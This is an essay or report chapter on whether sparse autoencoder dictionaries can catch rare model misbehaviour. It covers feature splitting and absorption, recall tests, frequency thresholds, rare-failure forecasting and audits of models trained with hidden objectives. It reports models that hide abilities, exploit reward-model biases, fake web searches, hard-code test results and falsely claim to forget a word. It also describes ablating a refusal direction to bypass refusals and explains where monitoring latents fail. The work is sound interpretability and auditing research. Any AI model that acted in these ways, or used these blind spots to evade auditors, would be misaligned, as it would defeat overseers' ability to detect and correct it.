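The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had one San Francisco latent and the largest had eleven, an example of feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the largest dictionary's Golden Gate Bridge latent. Splitting lowers the threshold frequency for narrow concepts, as do entirely new latents, like the earthquake latents that the smallest dictionary lacked.

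A broad concept can be split across several latents. Suppose a text mentions San Francisco once per 100,000 tokens. A single latent that covers every mention fires at that rate, but if eleven latents share the mentions equally, each fires only once per 1.1 million tokens and captures only a small part of the evidence. The coverage test on Claude 3 Sonnet would not reveal this splitting because it accepted latents that represent only part of a concept.

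Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting in Gemma Scope dictionaries with a small classifier that detects a word's first letter. They gave the classifier the best latent, then the best two, and so on, and counted a split if one more latent raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the score jumped with the second latent, because one latent fired on words starting with "l" and the other on words starting with "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both latents are easy to recognise, but an auditor who found only the lowercase latent would miss every word starting with "L".

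Now suppose eleven latents share a broad concept such as deception, and each fires on 8% of the concept's occurrences. The share of occurrences the auditor catches by watching all eleven depends on how much their firing overlaps. The last column below gives the chance that her earlier search succeeds, originally 35%, when only the recall changes.

| What she watches | Occurrences caught | Occurrences needed for a 95% chance of a firing | Success of the whole search |
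|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 8% | 36 | 7% |
| All eleven, firing on the same occurrences | 8% | 36 | 7% |
| All eleven, firing independently | 60% | 4 | 31% |
| All eleven, never firing together | 88% | 2 | 37% |

An auditor who takes one latent's firing rate as the concept's frequency would also underestimate that frequency by a factor of 12.5.

The first row may still be too optimistic, because it assumes the latent is equally likely to fire on every occurrence. If each latent covers a different kind of deception and the text she searches contains only one kind, the latent she happens to watch will probably never fire, no matter how much she searches.

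### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent still fires on most of the cases it represents, but not on those where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found this while testing whether latents track a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts asking for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the model's activations. Then they looked for the latent that best matched the probe for each letter.

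One latent in a dictionary of about 16,000 seemed to fire on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

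Training produces such a gap because of the sparsity penalty. If "starts with S" and "short" have orthogonal unit directions s and t, the word "short" gives the activation s + t. As with the "blue square" latent, a single latent pointing along s + t reconstructs this as well as separate latents for s and t would, with a penalty about 29% lower.

The general latent also has to not fire on "short", which is easy to achieve with the right encoder vector. If that vector is s − t, the latent's response to an ordinary S word is (s − t) · s = 1, and its response to "short" is (s − t) · (s + t) = 0. Its decoder direction can still be exactly s, so comparing that direction with the model's true feature would not reveal the problem.

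Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of samples, occur only together with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever both were present, so its recall was 80%. Both dictionaries had enough latents and were trained on 100 million examples, so the misses weren't caused by too few latents or too little data.

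In language models, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting removed the problem. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts a case only when none of the main latents fire and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the answer. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to a later token.

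*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates a related measure, the absorption score, with ten words that start with S. If the main latent fires on seven and other latents cover the remaining three, the score is 30%. The dictionary still covers all ten words, but an auditor who watches only the main latent has a recall of 70%.

### Where a safety latent might fail

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most where people need a latent to track a behaviour fully, such as bias or deception. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for deception and a specific one for AI systems that hide their abilities during a test. Every case of the second is also a case of the first, so training would favour silencing the general latent on those cases, for the same reason as with "short". The general latent would still fire on lying spouses and con artists, which probably make up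 most of its examples, so its description would look right, but it would miss the unusual case the auditor cares about.

Absorption happens only when the dictionary has a specific latent for a case, though, so a case too rare to have one should still activate the general latent. The cases most at risk are therefore distinctive and just common enough to have their own latents. A larger dictionary has latents for more of these cases, which can make its general latents less reliable. The auditor could still find the specific latent, but only if she recognises that it is relevant. Someone looking for "starts with S" would have little reason to open a latent described as "the word short".

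This is an extrapolation from spelling, where every word has a definite first letter and the hierarchy is exact. No one seems to have measured absorption for a safety concept. Doing so would require a reliable way to tell when the concept is present.

### Measuring recall

In July 2024, Nicholas Turner and two colleagues at Anthropic tried to solve that problem by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each from 0 to 10 for relevance to a concept. They then ran the snippets rated 9 or 10 through Claude 3 Sonnet and checked whether the concept's latent fired on any token. They did this for the four latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples.

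The sample contained too few relevant snippets to measure recall for the Golden Gate Bridge. It had about 20 million tokens, in which a concept at the largest dictionary's threshold would appear only once or twice. Measuring a recall near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 occurrences, which for such a concept means more than a billion tokens. Claude would have to read about 9 million snippets to find them.

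The other three latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not fire on most of the snippets that Claude rated highly relevant. The brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres after injury, which Claude had rated 10. The tourist attractions latent missed a passage about Angkor Wat. Each was among the 10% of latents that fired most often on its concept, but was far from the best. One latent, for the history of tourist attractions, fired on every highly relevant snippet about attractions. An auditor can therefore pick a latent with an apt description and overlook another with much better recall.

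Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found much higher figures with a different method. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which a latent fires, with no description of the latent, and had it write ten similar texts. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 on Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 on those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled.

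A few latents with high interpretability scores often failed to fire on new texts. In one dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were a fair test, human judges compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with real examples that had succeeded. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for a control group of real examples.

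The two methods probably give different results because they measure different things. Turner's team started from a concept that people had named, while Tian and colleagues started from each latent's own examples. A "starts with S" latent that misses "short" could score well on Tian's test, since texts modelled on its examples would seldom contain "short". An auditor starts with a concept, so Turner's July 2024 figures are closer to her situation. They come from only three latents, though, and a low figure can mean either that the latent misses cases of its concept or that its description was too broad. Anthropic noted both possibilities a month later for a "flower" latent that fires on a description of one kind of flower and not another. In either case, an auditor relying on that latent would miss the second kind.

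Neither method covers the rare concepts discussed here. Tian and colleagues tested only latents that supplied 15 examples in 2 million tokens, a rate about 90 times the largest Claude dictionary's threshold. This requirement and a check that latents still fire on shortened passages excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries.

### Competition for a fixed number of places

In a TopK dictionary, only the k highest-scoring latents can fire. A latent can therefore stop firing because others respond more strongly, even if its own response has not changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests how often this happens when a text is paraphrased.

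The reported decline in sensitivity as GPT-2 dictionaries grew came mostly from k, which increased along with dictionary size. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* separates the two effects by training dictionaries with nine combinations of size and k, three times each. Averaged over dictionary sizes, a rare latent that fired on the original text also fired on a reworded version 64.5% of the time at k = 32, 59.1% at k = 64 and 49.7% at k = 128. Dictionary size changed this rate by less than 2 percentage points.

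Raising k, the number of latents allowed to fire, may not help a weak latent fire reliably, because the scores around the cutoff crowd together and a small change in wording can reorder them. The last latent to fire and the first to miss the cutoff were almost tied on 54% of inputs at k = 128, compared with 10% at k = 32. In one case, a rare latent ranked 128th on the original sentence and 155th on the rewording, so it stopped firing. Among the firings closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

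Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher average sensitivity in dictionaries where more latents are active. Two thirds of their example passages were those on which a latent fired most strongly, far above any cutoff. The rewording test counts every firing, including weak ones that a smaller k would probably have excluded. A lower score at k = 128 may therefore mean that the dictionary has more unreliable firings rather than fewer reliable ones. This gives an auditor reason to distrust a single weak firing, but it doesn't show that a smaller k would catch more occurrences.

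In this test, "rare" means firing on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Latents that fire less often had too few activations in the data to score, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that occur once in a million tokens.

### Nested dictionaries and other training methods

Matryoshka dictionaries, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, are the best-known remedy for absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose several sizes m and add up the reconstruction errors:

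Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The motivating example comes from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. In a nested dictionary, the general latent can sit in an early group and the Lily latent in a later one. If the general latent did not fire on "Lily", the early group would have to reconstruct the word without its female part, and the loss would rise.

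On artificial features arranged in a tree, the nested dictionary recovered the general features, while an ordinary one absorbed them. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents per token, nested dictionaries had much less absorption and less overlap between latents, but their reconstruction was slightly worse and training took somewhat longer. Similarly, in the tests on 16,384 artificial features, the Matryoshka design had the best latents but a poor reconstruction.

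Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka latents also falls as dictionaries grow. Nesting also protects a general latent only from latents in later groups. The early groups are small and mostly represent common concepts, so a general latent for something as rare as hiding one's abilities would probably end up in the last group. The specific latents that could absorb it would be there too, and the extra loss terms would not protect it from them.

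Other training methods also reduce absorption. *C²R* (2026) makes latents behave consistently across samples, and reports less absorption than BatchTopK, Matryoshka and one other design on Gemma 2 2B and a model with about 8 billion parameters. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduces absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B by disrupting patterns of words that occur together. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* addresses the unstable ranks in TopK dictionaries with an extra loss term that keeps a latent above its closest competitors when the wording changes. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5% with almost no loss of reconstruction, but it made no real difference on Gemma 2 9B.

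### Reading groups of latents

An auditor who can't retrain the dictionary can watch several latents at once, which works well for some common categories. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), a classifier using only a compact group of latents identified parts of speech about as well as one using the whole dictionary. Turner's team found latents that filled some of the gaps, such as one that fires close to the word "brain" where the brain sciences latent often doesn't. But even with groups of latents, they couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept.

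How to combine the latents depends on the concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that count as active only when all their latents fire. This rule suits a concept like New York City, which lies where two broader latents overlap. The paper proves that, in penalty-based SAEs, such a group can pick out a concept exactly only if no input outside the concept is a mixture of the concept's examples.

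A split or absorbed concept needs the opposite rule, which counts the concept as detected when any one latent fires. Under this rule, a false alarm from any latent is also a false alarm for the group. If each of eleven latents fires wrongly on one token in 100,000, the group could do so on one in about 9,000. Recall rises in proportion to the false alarms only if the latents never fire together on the concept.

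The group of latents that fires for a concept can also change with context. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the latents that fire on a noun keep firing when it is given adjectives, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They built 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each and looked only at the noun's tokens. Many changes that people would consider minor substantially altered the set of active latents. This is partly unavoidable in a TopK dictionary, because once all k places are taken, a latent for "yellow" can fire only by displacing another.

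Someone also has to choose the group. The part-of-speech and first-letter classifiers learned from labelled words which latents to use. An auditor looking for a behaviour that nobody has observed has no labelled examples, so she would have to write them herself or have a language model write them. The group would then cover only the kinds of case she or the model had thought of.

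## How often a behaviour appears in the text a dictionary learns from

The auditor is looking for a disposition, meaning that the model behaves in a certain way under certain conditions, even if it seldom does so. A London borough has one obvious frequency, how often text mentions it, but a disposition such as lying has at least three: how often text describes someone lying, how often the model represents itself as lying, and how often it lies. Descriptions of lying are common in novels and court reports, but a model trained on them could still hardly ever lie.

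In their warning about latents for lying, Templeton and colleagues also distinguish between knowing about lying, being able to lie, and actually lying. They weren't surprised that Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for deception and power-seeking, since its training text surely included many stories of betrayal and killer robots. They are more interested in when such latents fire.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* includes an experiment on how Claude represents itself. The researchers asked it questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and kept the latents that fired strongly on these but not on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included some for ghosts and souls, for robots, and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Latents that a dictionary learned from stories can therefore fire when someone asks the model about itself. But a latent for dangerous AI may fire only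 because the model is explaining that it is harmless, so these firings are weak evidence of how the model behaves.

Data from OpenAI suggest that how often a model does something can differ greatly from how often people write about it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies to ChatGPT users. In 35.2 of every 100,000, it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. People often write about extremism but hardly ever about chatbots that fake a search. A dictionary trained on web text would probably have latents for extremism and none for the fake search, although the model fakes searches this way nearly eight times as often as it produces disallowed extremist content.

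### Frequency depends on the training text

A concept can be rare in one body of text and common in another. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about the process that oversees it in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. Such reasoning would therefore appear about 500 times as often in a dictionary's training data if the data came from those tests instead of real conversations.

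The most extreme case is a frequency of zero. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o. The team trained the dictionary on the base model (the version before it is trained to be an assistant) with 136 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training text, then applied it to conversations with later versions. If all its latents are alive, a concept at its 1/N threshold would have appeared about 65,000 times in that text. A behaviour the model acquired only in later training would not have appeared at all, and neither more latents nor more text of the same kind would help the dictionary learn it.

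A behaviour that depends on a rare condition may be missing from the dictionary's training text. If a model writes insecure code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the training text never contains that phrase, the dictionary is trained on no examples of the behaviour. Pre-training text was also written by people rather than by the model. A dictionary trained on it learns a deception latent from characters who deceive, and that latent will fire on the model's own deception only if the model represents both kinds of deception in the same way.

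Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude sees in use, yet several latents fired across a wide variety of prompts in that format. Others fired on relevant images, although the training text had no images.

### Web text against chat text

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how much a dictionary's training text matters for one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They had a known target to look for, because earlier work had found that a single direction controls refusal in many chat models. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing it from a model's activations stops the model from refusing.

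They trained two dictionaries on the middle layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Each had 32,768 latents and learned from 400 million tokens, one from the Pile, a collection of web text, and the other from real conversations with chatbots. They wrapped the web text in the model's chat format, so the format alone can't explain the difference between the dictionaries.

A single latent from the chat dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the web dictionary. The web dictionary's closest latent fired on mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb". The chat dictionary had a latent that fired at the end of harmful requests, and removing its direction bypassed refusals on 100 test requests slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The usual quality score showed only a small difference between the two dictionaries. On chat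 text, the web dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary 81%.

Kissane and colleagues think the cause is frequency, since the Pile has plenty of text about harm but far fewer harmful instructions. A dictionary of this size has a 1/N threshold of about one occurrence per 33,000 tokens. They also found that a dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat text gave a better result than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. These results come from one small model, one design and one dictionary for each combination. They did not test whether a larger web dictionary would have found the latent, as the frequency explanation predicts it would.

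Later work suggests the problem is less severe. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on the base versions of six larger models, using 2 billion tokens of web text for each. When they applied these to the chat versions, reconstruction of chat text was only 7–9% worse. In Gemma 2 2B, no single latent came close to the refusal direction, but a weighted sum of 64 latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with it. Removing this approximation from the activations reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, the same as removing the true direction.

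They conclude that later training mostly changes when existing features fire and adds few new ones, which would make refusal a new use of existing features. However, a dictionary trained only on a base model has no latents for features that form later, so it would show existing features firing whether or not new ones had formed. The 64 latents also left about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be a feature that formed later.

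### A rare behaviour as a combination of common features

The refusal result supports the more hopeful view that several broader latents can together pick out a rare behaviour, as they can with New York City. For example, a model that hides its abilities during a test might activate latents for secrecy, exams and AI assistants, all of which are common enough to be in a modest dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues give an example in which a latent for a general concept was enough, without one specific to the behaviour. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas from their smallest dictionary was active. When they raised this latent to twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it can't forget.

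They also noticed that many latents fire on both general discussion of a topic and concrete cases of it, such as one that fires on essays about security vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. They therefore hope that a dictionary whose training text discusses a safety problem in the abstract will catch actual instances. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* gives some evidence against relying on this. It tested latents in Gemma 2 that track whether a question can be answered, and found that they worked inconsistently outside the kind of question used to find them.

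Combinations of latents help the auditor if ordinary text rarely produces them. If three latents each fired independently on one token in 1,000, all three would coincide once per billion tokens on average, so a single coincidence in a search of 10 million tokens would be worth reading. But latents for related concepts don't fire independently. For example, latents for AI, secrecy and tests can all fire on text about an assistant that declines to give a student exam answers, or on a story about a robot being secretive about a test.

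Suppose three latents that together indicate a behaviour also coincide without it once per 100,000 tokens, and the behaviour occurs once per 100 million. In 100 million tokens, an auditor would expect about 1,000 false coincidences and one real one. If she reads 50 of them at random, she has about a 5% chance of seeing the real one. The latents work perfectly in this example, but they coincide too often without the behaviour for it to stand out.

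She also has to know which combination to look for, because a search for unusual ones would flag nearly every passage. If 300 latents fire on a token, they form about 45,000 pairs and 4.5 million triples. A dictionary of a million latents has more than 10¹⁷ possible triples, so almost any new passage will contain some she has never seen.

### Estimating how rarely a model misbehaves

The simplest way to estimate how often a model shows a behaviour is to sample its outputs and count, which doesn't require a dictionary. If the behaviour is absent from 1,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence takes about 3 million samples without the behaviour.

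Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small sample by measuring a probability for each query. A query that produces a harmless reply today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Call this chance p. They convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. If the scores have a well-behaved tail (a Gumbel tail, one of three standard shapes in the statistics of extremes), then the score exceeded by only one query in n satisfies

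log(1/n) = aψ + b

The parameters a and b are fitted to the ten highest scores in the sample, and the line is extended to larger n. For example, suppose the worst 1% of queries have p of at least 10⁻⁴ and the worst 0.1% have p of at least 10⁻³. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and on the extended line it falls by another quarter each time n grows tenfold. For the worst of 100,000 queries, the predicted −log p is 3.9, so p is about 2%.

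In their main test, the researchers asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave it multiple-choice scenarios about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the share of system prompts that would lead it to choose the misaligned answer. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical model.

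The largest deployment tested was about a thousand times the size of the sample, and all the queries came from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users start asking for different things. The multiple-choice answers may also poorly predict what the model does in open-ended work.

Other methods estimate p itself when it is very small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) add a vector to the model's activations to make harmful replies common. They then sample from this altered model and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This takes about 500 samples to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁴. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was made once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries, so for most of the requests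 a harmful reply was unlikely but possible. Small changes to the wording of a request could shift its probability by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to a whole deployment.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model still fails after safety training. The method reverses the change that training made to the model's token probabilities, continuing past the original model until the failure is common enough to count, then extrapolates back to the safety-trained model. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The method can estimate rates of about 10⁻⁵ from about 1,000 labelled samples, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. It needs access to the model from both before and after safety training.

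All of these methods require someone to define failure beforehand. So does *PosteriorBench* (2026), which poses the related problem of efficiently generating likely transcripts that show a given rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues are closer to the situation of an auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for. They take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and search the results for misbehaviour of any kind. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but they predicted 1.7 fake searches per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2.

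They also state a detection limit, which is unusual. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, they expect to find any new type of misbehaviour that occurs in more than about one reply in 35,000. They assume that their search finds every type that appears at least ten times, and they allow a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new types. They say a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

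### Once per million conversations

To compare a behaviour's rate with a dictionary's threshold, we need a rate per token. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, and each conversation has 2,000 tokens. If the model represents the behaviour on one token of that conversation, the behaviour occurs once per 2 billion tokens, a frequency of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the model represents it on 100 tokens, the frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁸. Both figures assume that the dictionary learns from the model's own conversations, so the behaviour appears in its training text at the same rate.

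The table shows how many times more common the behaviour would have to be, under the 1/N rule, for each dictionary to have an even chance of containing a latent for it. The first row assumes that all latents are alive.

| Dictionary | Alive latents | 1/N | Too rare by (active on 1 token) | Too rare by (active on 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal study | 32,768 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 61,000 times | 610 times |
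| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1.0 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,900 times | 19 times |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 11.7 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 170 times | 1.7 times |
| GPT-4 | 15 million | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 130 times | 1.3 times |
| Hypothetical | 1 billion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 times | common enough |

For an even chance, a dictionary would need 2 billion alive latents in the first case and 20 million in the second, which is not far beyond the largest dictionaries here. But the second case is too optimistic. The GPT-4 dictionary learned from 40 billion tokens, and that much conversation would include the behaviour only about 20 times. A hundred neighbouring tokens from one conversation share most of their context, so the dictionary would learn much less from them than from 100 separate examples.

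For a dictionary trained on web text, 1/N should be compared with how often web text depicts the behaviour, which could be zero or far above 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The largest Claude dictionary has a latent for biding one's time and hiding one's strength, so its training text probably depicts that concept at least once every 10 million tokens or so, about 200 times as often as the behaviour in this example occurs. The latent would help the auditor if it also fired in the one conversation in a million where the model hides its own strength, but checking this requires a model that is known to hide its strength.

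## Audits of models with known hidden behaviours

To check whether a latent fires on a model's own deception, researchers need a model they know is deceptive. They usually make one by training an ordinary model on examples or descriptions of a chosen behaviour, and often train it to deny having that behaviour. They then give the model to people or AI agents who don't know what they are looking for. The share who find the behaviour, with and without a dictionary, is the closest existing measurement to the hit rate of a laboratory test.

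### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The planted objective concerned reward models, the networks companies use during training to predict which answers people will prefer. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring answers higher when they recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

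*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then audited the model and three found the objective. Searching a dictionary was one of several techniques they used. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting the latents that fired. The dictionary probably had latents for the objective because its training text included the synthetic documents. An auditor looking for an objective that nobody planted would have no such documents to train the dictionary on.

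Three successes in four tries are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. Two methods that need no dictionary also worked on this model. One had the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. The other had it complete a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, and 11.4% of the completions did so. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 messages or 25 completions for a 95% chance of at least one hint.

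Sheshadri, Gupta and their co-authors rebuilt the model from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and trained it harder not to reveal its hidden behaviour. Both tricks then almost never worked in 100 samples each. The team next used a public dictionary trained on chats with the original Llama and not on the synthetic documents. They summed each latent's activation on the token that opens the assistant's turn and examined the top 20 latents. One of these also fired wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or writing a number with needless decimals.

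So a dictionary can have a useful latent for a planted behaviour that never appeared in its training text. This fits Galichin and colleagues' conclusion that later training mostly reuses existing features. But in the original Llama, the latent fires mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry, and also on text about machine learning. An auditor who read a description based on those examples would have little reason to suspect a hidden objective. The team already knew the objective when they found the latent. They ran no blind audit and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped in one.

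### A villain from ordinary text

The decisive latent in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* came from ordinary text. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. One version suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The team already knew about this behaviour, so they were looking for its cause. They ranked the dictionary's 2.1 million latents by how much more strongly each fired after the extra training, using 44 questions that tend to bring out bad answers. They then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see whether the model misbehaved. Among the ten latents with the strongest effect, the most effective was one the team calls the toxic persona, which fires on ordinary web text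 that quotes morally questionable characters. Its change in activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

This concept was probably not rare. If all 2.1 million latents are alive, the 1/N rule puts the dictionary's threshold at about one token in every sixteen novels, and villains speak far more often than that. Latents of this type also fire across long passages, which gives them more tokens to learn from. The result shows that a common concept can account for a surprising behaviour, but it provides no evidence about concepts near the threshold.

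The search would have been harder without the 44 questions. When the team ranked latents using only examples from the extra training data, the toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and three sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who examined the top 100 would have found all four, but would still have needed some test of misbehaviour to tell which latents mattered. Two of the ten latents were outside the top 1,000. This kind of search also requires a copy of the model from before the extra training.

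One experiment resembles the dilution series that chemists use to find a detection limit. The team used sets of 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. The model's answers became mildly misaligned once 75% of the examples were insecure code, or once 25% were subtly wrong health advice. At 5%, or 300 bad examples, the toxic persona latent was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score on the 44 questions was still zero. Here the dictionary was more sensitive than the behavioural test, although the team already knew which latent to watch.

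Some models trained on human-written answers gave replies that the test classified as misaligned, although the toxic persona latent was not very active in them. The team thinks these cases have a different cause, since the models were also slightly incoherent. The team also describes the study as a relatively easy audit, because the behaviour was known and prominent and the extra training was brief.

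### Fourteen behaviours, thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench is a larger test that measures what a dictionary adds. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrate it, or 40,000 documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models to deny the behaviour, which produced 56 models in total.

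An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for the hidden behaviours. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if at least one was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which had another AI model write many varied prompts and then collected the answers, raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. The dictionary tool showed the agent which latents fired on 50 general prompts, after removing tokens where the latents formed no coherent theme. It gave little benefit on any type of model. It used a public dictionary for the original Llama.

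The dictionary did help in some cases. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. A gap this large in the dictionary's favour would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from many. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two prompt-writing tools.

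The search broke down in different ways for two of the planted behaviours. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped, probably because none of the 50 prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, so any relevant latent didn't fire. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The dictionary surfaced a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

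The number of prompts limits what this tool can detect, however good the dictionary. If a behaviour activates its latent on a share q of prompts, the chance that at least one of 50 prompts activates it is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. This chance reaches 95% at q = 5.8%, or about one prompt in 17. For behaviours triggered more rarely, the tool would often have no activation of the latent to show.

Talking to a model is not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game run by Taylor and colleagues in which outside access was insufficient to identify the models that hid their abilities, which is the tendency our auditor is worried about.

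### Rules and causes

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each with a hidden rule instead of a hidden topic. Each model receives ten facts and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a decision tree to one to four of those facts. It learned this rule from 100,000 examples. An agent saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

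| What the agent received | Accuracy when the model gave no reasons |
|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% |
| Also the most relevant Gemma Scope latents, with descriptions | 74.9% |
| Also a measure of how strongly each fact affected the answer | 79.7% |

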